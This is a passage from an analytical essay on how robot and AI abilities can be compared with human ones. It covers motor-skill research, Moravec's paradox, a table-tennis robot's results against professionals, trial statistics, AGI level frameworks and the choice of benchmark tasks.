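| Speed and reaction | Answering a signal, fast repeated hand movements | Sewing machines for repetition, electronic switches for reaction |
| Steadiness and control | Holding the hand still, setting controls exactly | Machine tools, 19th century |
| Dexterity | Grasping, moving and assembling objects | Only special-purpose machines handling known parts |
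| Sight | Detail, distance, darkness, colour | Cameras and telescopes, in most respects |
| Hearing and speech | Faint sounds, direction, speaking clearly | Microphones, for faint sounds |

Machines were therefore ahead of people in strength and stamina in the age of steam, and in most of the other rows before anyone built a general-purpose robot, though no single machine was ahead in all of them. Even a machine that beat people at all 31 items could be a poor substitute for a human body, because O\*NET's sensory abilities cover only sight, hearing and speech. A robot with no sense of touch in its fingers would score no lower for lacking it.

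The list also comes from studies of how people differ, which can't detect an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree. Putting on a coat has no entry of its own because almost any adult can do it, so it doesn't distinguish one job applicant from another. It might still be harder for a robot than anything on the list.

The database also contains no human scores for a robot to beat. O*NET has eight analysts rate how much each occupation needs each ability. Their ratings show how much finger dexterity a job demands, but not how dexterous the workers are. Researchers who do test people don't always agree on what their tests measure. Hands and colleagues point out that one researcher classified the vertical jump as a measure of leg strength and another as one of explosiveness, while a modern set of tests uses jumping to assess balance.

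### The general motor factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the 1960s the American researcher Franklin Henry argued that movement is different. According to his *specificity hypothesis*, success at each physical task depends on its own cluster of abilities. On this view, a good tennis player has the separate abilities that tennis needs, rather than good coordination in general. Henry compared people's reaction times with how fast they moved once they had started, and found almost no correlation between the two.

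Other early results were similar. In 1930 Robert Seashore gave 50 adults eight tests of fine movement and found an average correlation of 0.25. *What is Trained Develops! Theoretical Perspective on Skill Learning* cites correlations of 0.03 to 0.31 between six balance exercises. At a correlation of 0.03, the better of two people at one exercise will also be better at the other about 51 per cent of the time, so good balance is barely a single ability, let alone a sign of general physical talent.

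The formula used earlier for mental tests gives the share of the differences between people that the best overall score accounts for. That share is 34 per cent for eight tests that all correlate at 0.25, 48 per cent for eight that correlate at 0.4 (the upper figure for mental tests in UK Biobank), and 12.5 per cent for eight unrelated tests. Seashore's tests therefore had something in common, but less than mental tests usually do.

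A modern experiment seems to support Henry more strongly. Kasuga, Heming and colleagues (2022), in *High intra-task and low inter-task correlations of motor skills in humans*, strapped the arms of 25 young adults into a robotic frame that recorded their movements. The participants reached for targets, hit falling balls, balanced a virtual ball on a bar, moved rapidly back and forth, and tracked a moving spot. Within a task, 16 to 53 per cent of pairs of measurements were significantly correlated, compared with 2.7 to 4.4 per cent of pairs from different tasks. The researchers then repeated the tests and grouped all the results by similarity. For 16 of the 25 people, the first and second sets of results ended up side by side. People seemed to have stable profiles of physical skill, rather than being good or bad at movement overall.

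But with only 25 participants, a correlation had to reach about 0.53 to count as significant. The experiment could not have detected correlations of the size that Seashore found, so it is better evidence against a strong general factor than against a weak one. Unreliable tests also lower the measured correlations. If people's scores on each of two tests correlate at 0.7 with their scores on the same test another day, a true correlation of 0.36 between the abilities will appear as 0.25.

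Hands and colleagues use arguments like these to defend a general motor ability. They cite a study of 1,619 ten-year-olds who did ten varied tasks, in which one factor explained 45 per cent of the variance. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 34 per cent for Seashore's tests, because the researchers first sorted the tasks into groups and then looked for a factor behind the groups. In another study they cite, one factor explained 40 per cent of the variance in children aged three and a half to six and a half, but only 20 per cent in older children. The general factor weakens as people grow up and practise different things.

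Even among ten-year-olds, different physical abilities can be fairly separate. *Dimensions of psychomotor performance* (Bös and Mechling, 2026) reports that, in 342 boys, strength, endurance and precision of movement together explained 40.1 per cent of the variance in more complex tests, such as obstacle-like runs and jumps. Only 10.6 of those percentage points were shared among the three abilities. If all three had been signs of one underlying ability, most of the explained variance should have been shared.

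Sprinting and distance running place different demands on muscle, and researchers have claimed that decathletes who are good at one tend to be poor at the other. But according to *Performance trade offs and individual quality*, the correlations those researchers measured between events were positive, and trade-offs appeared only after statistical adjustment. One of the adjustments was to keep only the top performers, which produces negative correlations whether or not a trade-off exists. For example, if everyone in a squad has about 20 points over two events, an athlete with 12 in the sprint must have about 8 in the distance race, even if fast sprinters in the wider population are usually good at both.

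The evidence therefore favours a weak general factor in adults over none. When the factor is weak, a person's overall score can depend substantially on which tests researchers choose. In *Exploration of the Specificity of Motor Skills Hypothesis*, Sigmundsson, Newell and colleagues (2021) gave 80 children two established sets of physical tests, and the total scores correlated at only 0.46. General factors that psychologists extracted from different sets of mental tests correlated at more than 0.95. Part of this gap arises because an extracted factor contains less noise than a raw total, but the gap is so large that noise probably doesn't explain all of it.

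A robot could still be better than people at every physical task, whether or not performance on those tasks is correlated. If it is better at only some of them, "physically superior" is less definite than "mentally superior". Any sensible set of mental tests can identify a person of average mental ability to compare with the robot. But a person who is average on one set of physical tests may be well above or below average on another, so even the choice of person for the comparison depends on which tests are used.

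### Moravec's paradox

Computers easily do some things that adults find hard, such as long division and chess, but do poorly at seeing, walking and picking things up, which small children do without apparent effort. In Scientific American, Moravec attributed this paradox to evolution. Our ancestors' ability to find food, escape predators, mate and protect their young depended on recognising things and finding their way. Hundreds of millions of years of selection made the brain an extremely good special-purpose computer for these tasks. Arithmetic made no difference to survival, so we do it with brain circuits that evolved for other tasks. He estimated that people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes what a few hundred, wired for arithmetic, could do in milliseconds.

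He concluded that the body was not the main obstacle to a humanlike robot, because factory robots already had arms good enough for manual work but lacked a brain to direct them. He expected that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots with minds like a lizard's, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage.

Housework still largely fits Moravec's paradox. Robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Yet a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000 performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, about the computing power that Moravec thought would match a human brain. By his standard, the skills that robots still lack are now a sign of failure. His figure for the brain may be too low, and programmers may need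 more time, but a shortage of computing power no longer seems enough to explain why robots struggle with housework.

The evolutionary explanation fits other results less well. It implies that the oldest skills should be the hardest to copy. Animals were running long before any of them had hands, so running should be harder for robots than handling objects. Yet robots outran people while still struggling to pass a baton. How easily engineers can simulate a task may be a better guide to its difficulty, because a simulated robot can practise millions of times without breaking anything. A flat track is easier to simulate than a damp towel or a sticky lid. This explanation also comes after the fact, but it accounts for why some ancient skills are much easier for robots than others.

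### Hardware and skill

A crane can lift more than any person, and a car can travel faster. Lifting capacity and speed are *properties of the hardware*, like a motor's maximum force or a camera's resolution, and an engineer can measure them without testing whether the machine can do anything useful. *Skill* is the ability to use the hardware to get a result when conditions vary. Physical tests for people measure the two together, because a person's skill can't be tested in a different body. The claim that a crane is physically superior to a builder is true only of its hardware, because the crane's driver has to supply the skill.

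Remote control lets researchers study a robot's physical ability separately from the skill that directs it. With most surgical robots, a surgeon moves a pair of handles and the robot repeats the movements inside the patient, filtering out tremor and, if the surgeon chooses, reducing three centimetres of hand movement to one. The robot is steadier than a human hand but has no surgical skill of its own.

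The same method can reveal weak hardware. In October 2025 a Wall Street Journal reporter watched NEO, a household robot made by 1X, take about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Since the operator already knew how to load a dishwasher, the delay must have come from the robot's body, its sensors or the link between them and the operator. This is evidence against Moravec's view that adequate bodies already existed and only the brain was missing.

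Lightning, the half-marathon winner with blades for hands, could not have opened a jar. Strong grippers alone would not fix this, because opening a stuck jar requires holding the glass firmly without breaking it, twisting, noticing the first slight movement of the lid, and easing off before the contents spill. Motors have been strong enough for generations. The difficult part is adjusting the force from moment to moment by touch. The Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson showed how much people rely on touch when he filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it. After he numbed her fingertips, she took several times as long, though her muscles were unaffected and she could still see what she was doing.

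It is hard to say whether feeling that a lid is about to give is a physical or a mental ability. Nursing raises the same problem. A nurse who turns a patient in bed needs to be strong, but also needs to notice a wince, work out which hip hurts and change the lift halfway through. If a robot lifts smoothly but misses the wince, one assessor might give it full marks for body and none for mind, while another might mark down its physical score for lifting the patient badly. Even when assessors agree about what happened, then, the physical and mental scores can depend on how they divide up the task, and adding the two scores could count the missed wince twice or not at all.

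### Table tennis

Table tennis provides the best evidence so far that a robot can compete with people at a task combining perception, planning and movement. Ace, built by Sony AI, is a fixed installation with a fast robotic arm that plays without a human operator. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against players who had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. It lost both its matches against players from Japan's professional leagues.

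A year later the robot was much better. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the robot's results from February to April 2026 against eight professionals. Each faced it in one session, except Shiomi, who faced it in two.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | Women's 5 | Yes | 100% |
| Kihara | Women's 13 | Yes | 100% |
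| Shiomi | Women's 32 | No | 75%, then 100% |
| Nagao | Women's 195 | No | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | Yes | 33% |
| Okano | Men's 179 | No | 100% |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | Yes | 50% |
| Ono | Men's 296 | No | 0% |

Ace plays at a professional level, but calling it "better than professionals" would be too strong. It beat a woman who had once ranked fifth in the world, but it lost every match to a man who had never ranked above 296th. After losing to it, Hirano guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around fiftieth among men. The results fit her guess about women better than her guess about men, because three of the four men won at least half their matches against Ace and none of the women did.

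Sony AI reports only a few matches against each opponent, and every player was new to Ace at the first meeting, so the results don't show how well a professional would do after studying Ace's habits for a month. Shiomi did worse the second time, but she is only one player, and Ace may have changed in between. Some games also ended 11–10, although the ordinary international rules require a two-point lead.

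Sony AI's engineers had changed Ace's hardware and skill since the 2025 matches. They fitted stronger motors to two joints, took more than four kilograms off the base, and cut the time to detect the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. They also trained a larger neural network, found better serves, and improved the simulation in which Ace practises, including its models of how the ball flies and bounces off the table and racket.

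Finding out how much each kind of change mattered would require testing the old software on the new hardware and the new software on the old. Even those tests might not give a single answer, because the effect of the hardware could depend on the software. Suppose the old robot won 20 per cent of its matches, either change alone raised this to 30 per cent, and both together raised it to 70 per cent. The new hardware would then add 10 percentage points with the old software and 40 with the new.

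Anticipation is just as hard to classify as mental or physical. Hirano said that wherever she hit the ball, Ace already seemed to be waiting there. In training, the engineers had rewarded it for moving early to where it would need to hit, which takes both quick motors and a good prediction of the ball's path. Hirano also said she couldn't exploit its emotions, as she would with a person who was discouraged or desperate to catch up. So some of Ace's advantage in a seemingly physical contest came from not having those emotions. Its hardest shots were about as fast as the professionals', but it could not match their most extreme spin.

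### Housework, surgery and the OECD's scales

Sport provides human opponents, but nobody has measured a human score to compare with the robots' 12 per cent success rate on household tasks. Margondai and colleagues plot that figure against a human baseline of 100 per cent, which they chose because people routinely do these tasks. This is reasonable for a rough comparison, since people are clearly far ahead. But people sometimes fail at household tasks too, such as when they burn dinner or drop a plate, so once robots approach 100 per cent, researchers will have to measure how often people fail.

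Robots have done much better at narrower tasks. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a surgical robot had clipped and cut the vessels of all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, without a human operator. The organs had already been removed from the animals, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing. It had learned from recordings of surgeons doing the procedure, and it was slower than they were.

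The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a more general assessment in June 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI on nine scales with five levels each, where level 5 is roughly human performance. They put AI at level 2 on the two scales that concern bodies, manipulation and robotic intelligence, and at level 3 on language and vision. A level 2 manipulation system can handle objects of different shapes, including moderately soft ones, but only in controlled surroundings with little clutter.

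These ratings show that AI was further from human level in handling objects than in using language, but they are a coarse guide. The levels are ranks, so level 2 doesn't mean 40 per cent of human ability. Handling a jar takes sight, touch and planning together, so a robot that did fairly well on the separate scales might still drop it. The scales also end at about human level, like the AGI score out of 100, so they can't show superiority.

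### Eighteen successes in twenty

Robots usually have different bodies and are tested in different places, so they are harder to compare than language models, which can all be given the same exam. Global Times (2026) lists a lack of unified standards among the humanoid robot industry's problems, and reports a suggestion that competitions could help by setting common rules for robots' dimensions, batteries and joints. Even a single robot's body can change between events. Tiangong Ultra's technical director told the paper that the same robot sprinted and jumped at the 2026 games, but with small changes to its waist, which has to rotate for running and tilt for jumping.

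Companies also choose which videos to publish. If a robot succeeds at a task one time in five and its makers film 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. A genuine video of that success would show only that the robot can sometimes do the task. A video can also hide the fact that a person is controlling the robot. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a clip of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the picture moving in time with the robot's, and Musk added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously.

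Published experiments avoid these problems if the researchers report every attempt and say who was in control, but they often include very few attempts, because each one takes time and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. If a robot folds a towel successfully in 18 out of 20 trials, the standard formula for a 95 per cent range puts its true success rate between about 70 and 97 per cent. A robot with a true rate of 70 per cent would still succeed at least 18 times in about one out of every 28 sets of 20 trials. For the eight gallbladders, the same formula gives a true rate of at least 68 per cent.

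A second robot that folded the towel 15 times out of 20 would have a range of 53 to 89 per cent. Most of that range overlaps with the first robot's, so the trials would not show which robot was better. Narrowing the range to three percentage points either side of 90 per cent would take nearly 400 trials. At five minutes each, including putting the towel back, that is about 32 hours for one task and one robot.

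Showing that a robot is reliable enough to sell is harder still. Moravec's customers wanted six months without trouble. A household robot that did 50 chores a day would do about 9,000 in that time. To have an even chance of completing them all without a mistake, it could fail at no more than one chore in 13,000. Twenty successes in a row are far too few to show this, because a robot that failed at one chore in seven would still have such a run about 5 per cent of the time.

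## Which humans and which machines are compared

A company's claim that its robot cooks better than humans could mean any of six things, depending on which humans the robot has to beat (the *reference population*).

| Reference population | What the robot cook has to beat |
|---|---|
| A typical adult | Somebody who makes the family's dinner |
| A median professional | The cook in the middle of all paid cooks |
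| The best person at each task | The best baker at bread, the best sushi chef at sushi, and so on |
| The best all-rounder | The one chef who does best across the whole menu |
| A team | A restaurant's full kitchen staff |
| A whole profession | Everything that all the world's cooks can do between them |

These comparisons don't always get harder from top to bottom. A kitchen team can serve a banquet for 300, which no chef could do alone, but the best chef may make a better omelette without the team.

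### The average runner and the record holder

In September 2026, researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology reported that RAIBO2, a four-legged robot, had run a marathon in 4:19:52 on one battery charge. This is slightly faster than the human average, according to Krywko in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, but more than twice the men's world record of 1:59:30, which Sabastian Sawe of Kenya set in London in April. The claim that RAIBO2 runs a marathon faster than humans therefore holds for the average runner but not for Sawe, who was two hours and twenty minutes faster.

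The "average" presumably refers to people who finish marathons. Most adults have never trained for one and could not run the distance, so the robot would rank much higher among adults in general.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale of five "Levels of AGI" that specifies which humans machines are compared with. The paper gives examples of programs that had reached each level at a narrow task.

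| Level | Standing among humans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved imaginary blocks |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistant Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The writing checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
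| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100 per cent of humans | The chess program Stockfish |

The percentiles count only adults who have the skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. This matters a lot for rare skills. Suppose that 50 adults in a thousand play the violin and a robot plays better than 25 of them. The robot is at the 50th percentile of violinists, which is Level 2. But it also plays better than the 950 adults who can't play, so it beats 97.5 per cent of all adults, just short of the figure for Level 4. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Level 2. For skills like the violin, median human performance is far below Level 2, because the median human can't play.

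The gap between Level 4 and Level 5 is larger than it looks from the percentiles. If ten million people have a skill, about 100,000 of them are above the 99th percentile, and a Level 5 machine has to beat all of them. Even the Go program KataGo might not reach Level 5 at Go, because an amateur who knows its weakness can beat it.

To reach a level as a general system, a machine must perform at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify the share of tasks, but expect it to be very high and probably not 100 per cent. A superintelligence, their top level for general systems, must therefore outperform every human on a wide range of mental tasks, though people could still be better at a few.

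Some other definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, do not specify which humans it must outperform. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to Level 4, but a company that only wanted to replace its average employee might be satisfied with Level 2.

A more recent DeepMind framework uses a broader group of adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition, and propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose an educated adult, but "well-educated" could mean a school-leaver or somebody with a doctorate, so researchers would not know whom to recruit.

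The most demanding profile Burnell and colleagues describe is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. They consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample at each faculty, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum also depends on sample size, so "better than everyone we tested" is a much weaker claim after a small study than after a large one. If IQ scores followed a bell curve all the way up, the best of 100 people would typically score about 138 and the best of a million about 173.

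### The best person at each task

Very few people are near the top at everything, but some probably are. If scores in the ten faculties followed bell curves and every pair correlated at 0.4 (the upper figure for mental tests in UK Biobank), about one person in 800,000 would be in the top 1 per cent in all ten. If the faculties were uncorrelated, the figure would be one in 10²⁰, and almost certainly nobody alive would qualify.

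No actual person meets the standard of being the best in the world at every task. In six of the decathlon's events (the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres, the long jump, the high jump and the pole vault), for example, the best marks of six specialists would earn a total of 7,475 points. These marks include Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds and the 6.31 metres that Mondo Duplantis vaulted in March 2026. Kevin Mayer earned 5,468 points in the same six events when he set the decathlon record.

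*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes full AGI by combining the most capable people into one imagined person who also speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

Whether this standard is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital can hire one person to operate and another to do the accounts, so it has no reason to accept a robot that operates worse than its surgeon just because the surgeon can't do accounts. For the hospital, comparing the robot with the best person at each task is strict but fair. But if the question is whether one robot is more capable than any one human, it is unfair to make the robot compete against six athletes, and equally unfair to let several robots compete against Mayer, as happens when we pool the best marks from Beijing.

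### Coders, writers and a machine that can do both

A team can set a higher standard than any of its members. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give a simple example as part of an economic model of firms that employ people and AI. Each coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer has the reverse. The firm needs both skills, so the model measures competence by the harmonic mean, a kind of average that a single low score pulls down sharply:

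competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. For a team, the model first averages each skill across the members. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both coding and writing, so its competence is 5.

Now suppose a machine has a skill of 4 at both coding and writing. Its competence is 4, more than twice that of any coder or writer but lower than the balanced team's. Adding identical machines would not raise it, because their skills would still average 4 and 4. The people do better together because they have different strengths, and their team doesn't need to be perfectly balanced. Three writers and one coder average 3 at coding and 7 at writing, which gives a competence of 4.2, still higher than the machine's. With four writers and one coder, competence falls to about 3.8, below the machine's.

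Averaging skills across team members is a simplification. The coder could do all the coding and the writer all the writing, and the quality of both might then be 9. A machine with a skill of 8 at both would beat the team's average but lose to a team that divided the work this way.

Imas and colleagues call the full range of average profiles that a group's members can produce its *capability envelope*. For the coders and writers, it is the straight line from (9, 1) to (1, 9), with the balanced team in the middle. The model also gives every person and machine a coordination score, *c*, which determines how well a firm copes with growth. Output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

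best size = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best firm size is six people. As *c* approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues use this threshold to distinguish four regimes of AI.

| Regime | Skill at tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average person's competence, but not above the best human at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 |
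| Supercompetent AI | Above every human at every task | No higher than 1 |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human at every task | Above 1 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above every human at every task | Above 1 and above every human |

In the example, the machine with a skill of 4 at both tasks is minimal AGI if its coordination is at least 0.78, the human average, and below 1. It can therefore be better than the average person but worse than a well-chosen team.

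The paper's formal model defines two of the regimes differently from the table, which can change how a machine is classified. In the model, an AI is minimal AGI if its profile lies within the human capability envelope, and superintelligent if it dominates the envelope. The example also includes specialist coordinators, who have the highest human coordination score, 0.97. A machine with skills of 10 and 10 and a coordination score of 0.98 dominates the envelope, so it is superintelligent by the formal definition. By the table's definitions it is only supercompetent, because its coordination score is below 1.

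In this model, a machine that beats the best specialist at every skill also beats every team's average skills, because an average can't exceed the highest score in it. Outside the model, people can combine their efforts. Twenty people can lift a small car that none of them could lift alone, so a robot stronger than the strongest person might still be weaker than twenty ordinary people combined.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to surpass groups of experts who work under the same constraints, including price caps. For each family of tasks, the machine's average lead divided by its standard error must reach a threshold such as 2. This tests whether the lead is likely to be real, not how large it is. Suppose a machine leads by an average of 1 point over 25 tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is 10/√25,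 or 2, so the machine scores 0.5 and fails. With the same average and standard deviation over 900 tasks, the standard error would be a third of a point, and the machine would score 3 and pass.

### Better tools and a moving bar

People become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard a machine has to beat also rises. Sawe set his marathon record in shoes weighing less than 100 grams, according to NDTV's *Sebastian Sawe's 1:59:30 Masterclass* (2026). Eliud Kipchoge had run 1:59:40 in 2019, but that time did not count as a record, partly because he wore specialised shoes and the organisers departed from the standard rules for pacing and drinks.

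Unlike athletics, mental work has no rulebook for which tools people may use. A historian with a library, a laptop and an AI assistant can answer far more questions than the same historian without them. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving study participants the same tools as the AI systems. Otherwise, a test of memory for historical events could compare a person's memory with a machine's ability to search the internet.

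Morris and colleagues leave open whether the human in the comparison should have tools, because the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they might compare it with a human driver who has modern safety aids, since that person would otherwise be driving. This is sensible, but a car that beat the drivers of 2015 could lose to those of 2030 just because the drivers' aids had improved.

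Genewein and colleagues point out that if people may use AI, they could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Their comparison therefore fixes how many humans take part, how long they have and which tools they use. At a minimum, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and it should take at most a tenth of the time. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work, while the machine would have at most one year.

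The experts can leave tasks that don't benefit from a crowd, such as playing a game of chess, to their best member. Genewein and colleagues prefer this standard to defining superintelligence as the point where people have nothing left to add, which might be much harder to reach.

Fixing the year keeps the standard constant, but it leaves open whether the experts may invent new tools during their ten years. In the decade after 2010, DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold above the world's top scientists at this task. If the hypothetical experts could build something similar, a superintelligence would have to beat that too. If they could not invent tools, it is unclear how they would spend ten years on a problem that requires new ones. DeepMind's researchers also had chips that did not exist in 2010, so their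 progress doesn't show how far the hypothetical experts would get.

The choice of year could also give the machine an unfair advantage. In 2012, biologists showed that a system called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. A machine with access to CRISPR might beat the experts of 2010 at editing genes just because it had a better tool. A fair comparison would have to limit the machine to the technology of 2010 or leave out tasks that later inventions affect.

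This standard is much more definite than "smarter than humans", but nobody can test it directly, because today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010 and no employer will assign 30,000 of them to one problem for a decade. There can still be indirect evidence. If many specialists failed to solve a problem in the decades before 2010 and a machine solves it in a month, the machine may well have beaten the hypothetical group on that problem. This evidence isn't conclusive, because specialists who work separately may achieve less than a coordinated group.

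### A chess engine, a crane and a car

A forecast about "robots" could likewise refer to one robot, one model running in many bodies, or all machines together. A chess engine, a crane and a car can between them outplay the world chess champion, outlift the strongest weightlifter and outpace the fastest sprinter. If all machines count together, they surpassed people at these three tasks years ago, even though the crane is of little use to anyone who doesn't know how to drive it.

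The machines in the shed are less like a single system than the human brain is, because a person has to choose, start and operate them. Burnell and colleagues note that the brain also has various systems and modules with different functions. But these work together without outside help. If engineers added a program that took requests, picked the right machine and controlled it, the shed would be much more like a single system.

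Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools, because its components may be hard to separate and people will use them together. They acknowledge that this can make a model seem more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Goldfeder and colleagues might object less to the shed, since they favour specialised systems. But their measure, learning speed, also depends on what counts as part of the system. If an engineer adds a lawnmower in an afternoon, the system has learned a new skill in that time only if it includes the engineer.

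Tiangong Ultra is a harder case, because its waist needed small adjustments between sprinting and jumping. A human athlete who changes shoes between events is still the same athlete, but athletes change their own shoes, and new shoes don't alter how the spine bends. There is no natural point at which an adjusted robot becomes a different one, so rules that let a technician adjust a robot's waist must also specify whether the technician may lengthen its legs or replace them with wheels.

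"The same robot" could also mean different robots of the same model. Identical robots are interchangeable for many purposes, but not in a contest that tests endurance. Mayer had to run the 1,500 metres at the end of two days, after nine other events. Ten identical robots could each do one event with a full battery and cool motors.

Software is even easier to copy. One program could control a surgical arm, a forklift and a delivery robot, or run as a million copies at once. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, and they compare it with a large group of experts to avoid separating individuals from collectives. This keeps the two sides roughly comparable. A million copies of a mediocre translation program could translate more pages than any human translator even if none of the pages were good, so comparing their total output with one person's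 would be a poor measure of their ability.

### What a "one system" rule must specify

A forecaster who wants to count only single systems has to settle at least six points.

1. *Parts.* The rule should list the bodies, programs and tools that belong to the machine before anyone chooses the tasks. Otherwise, its makers could add a crane after learning that the test involves lifting.
2. *Human help.* The rule must say whether people may steer the machine, choose its tools or repair it. RAIBO2 had a camera but no software to interpret the road, so a person steered it remotely throughout the marathon.
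3. *Changes between tasks.* If the machine needs a different waist for jumping, the rule must say who may fit it and whether the time taken counts.
4. *Copies.* The rule must limit how many copies can take part and say whether a fresh one can replace one that has overheated.
5. *Memory.* If a patient tells one robot that her hip hurts and another robot lifts her, the robots should count as one system only if the second robot has that information.
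6. *Resources.* The rule must set limits on energy, money, time and access to outside help such as the internet.

The same rules need to apply to the humans and the machines. People should be allowed to form a team if several copies of a machine can share the work, and to search the internet if the machine can.

Under a strict rule that allows only one robot and no human help, RAIBO2's marathon would not count. Tiangong Ultra's sprint and jump would count as one robot's achievements only if the same robot did both and could adjust its own waist. A frail person who lives alone with one robot needs the strict rule, but a warehouse owner can reasonably use a looser one, because she needs the boxes moved, however many robots or technicians that takes.

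## Why winning at many tasks is not yet overall ability

A machine can beat people at every task on a list and still not be superior overall, because no list contains everything people do. People who claim that machines have overtaken humans usually argue from such a list. They have to assume that the tested tasks are a fair sample of the rest, that success at them will carry over to new tasks, and that a machine can combine separate tasks into larger work without performing much worse. Any of these assumptions can be false even if every score on the list is correct.

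### Who picks the tasks

Suppose a robot beats human caretakers at all 50 tasks in a test. If the testers drew those tasks at random from a complete list of caretaking work, we could be 95 per cent confident that the robot would win at about 94 per cent or more of the whole list, because a robot that won at less than that would have at most about a 5 per cent chance of winning all 50 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the robot's makers chose the tasks, the same result would show only that it wins at those 50.

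There is no complete list of mental tasks, so anyone testing for overall ability has to choose which ones to include. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the choice of tasks, people and conditions largely determines whether a system counts as AGI. The paper examines the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles or efficiency of learning, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones was the only person who chose and scored the definitions, so other assessors might reach different conclusions.

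The paper also recommends asking who benefits from a definition. A company that profits from a particular verdict may still be right, but its definition and its choice of tasks deserve the same suspicion as a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

The choice of tasks can also make machines look weak. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test AI models in eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They leave out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. The best model scored 12 per cent. This may be a good test for an investor, but it shows little about how well AI would do insurance work.

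Even testers with no stake in the result tend to pick tasks that are easy to mark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes a widely quoted measure called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses software tasks that a computer can mark. Companies can also train models on tasks like these by rewarding correct answers automatically, so models tend to improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to test. In November 2026 METR added tasks that require more judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

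### Skill and the ability to learn

Even a fair sample of today's tasks leaves out future ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at known tasks is weak evidence of skill at new ones. Developers can make a program better at a known task, without making it better at new ones, by building in their own knowledge of the task or by giving the program enormous amounts of practice.

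He illustrates the effect of practice with a very simple program. It stores a huge number of recorded situations, each with a good response. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar recorded one and copies the response. With enough recordings, it could excel at any video game, because engineers can generate as many as they like. But more recordings would not make it any better at handling a situation unlike all of them.

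OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games. But once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

When a person is good at a task, we usually take it as evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could probably have learned something else. A chess program may lack any such ability, because its programmers may have done all the learning. Chollet concludes that no single skill demonstrates intelligence except the skill of learning many different things.

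He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills across a range of tasks. In simplified form, a system's score for reaching a given skill at a task is

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

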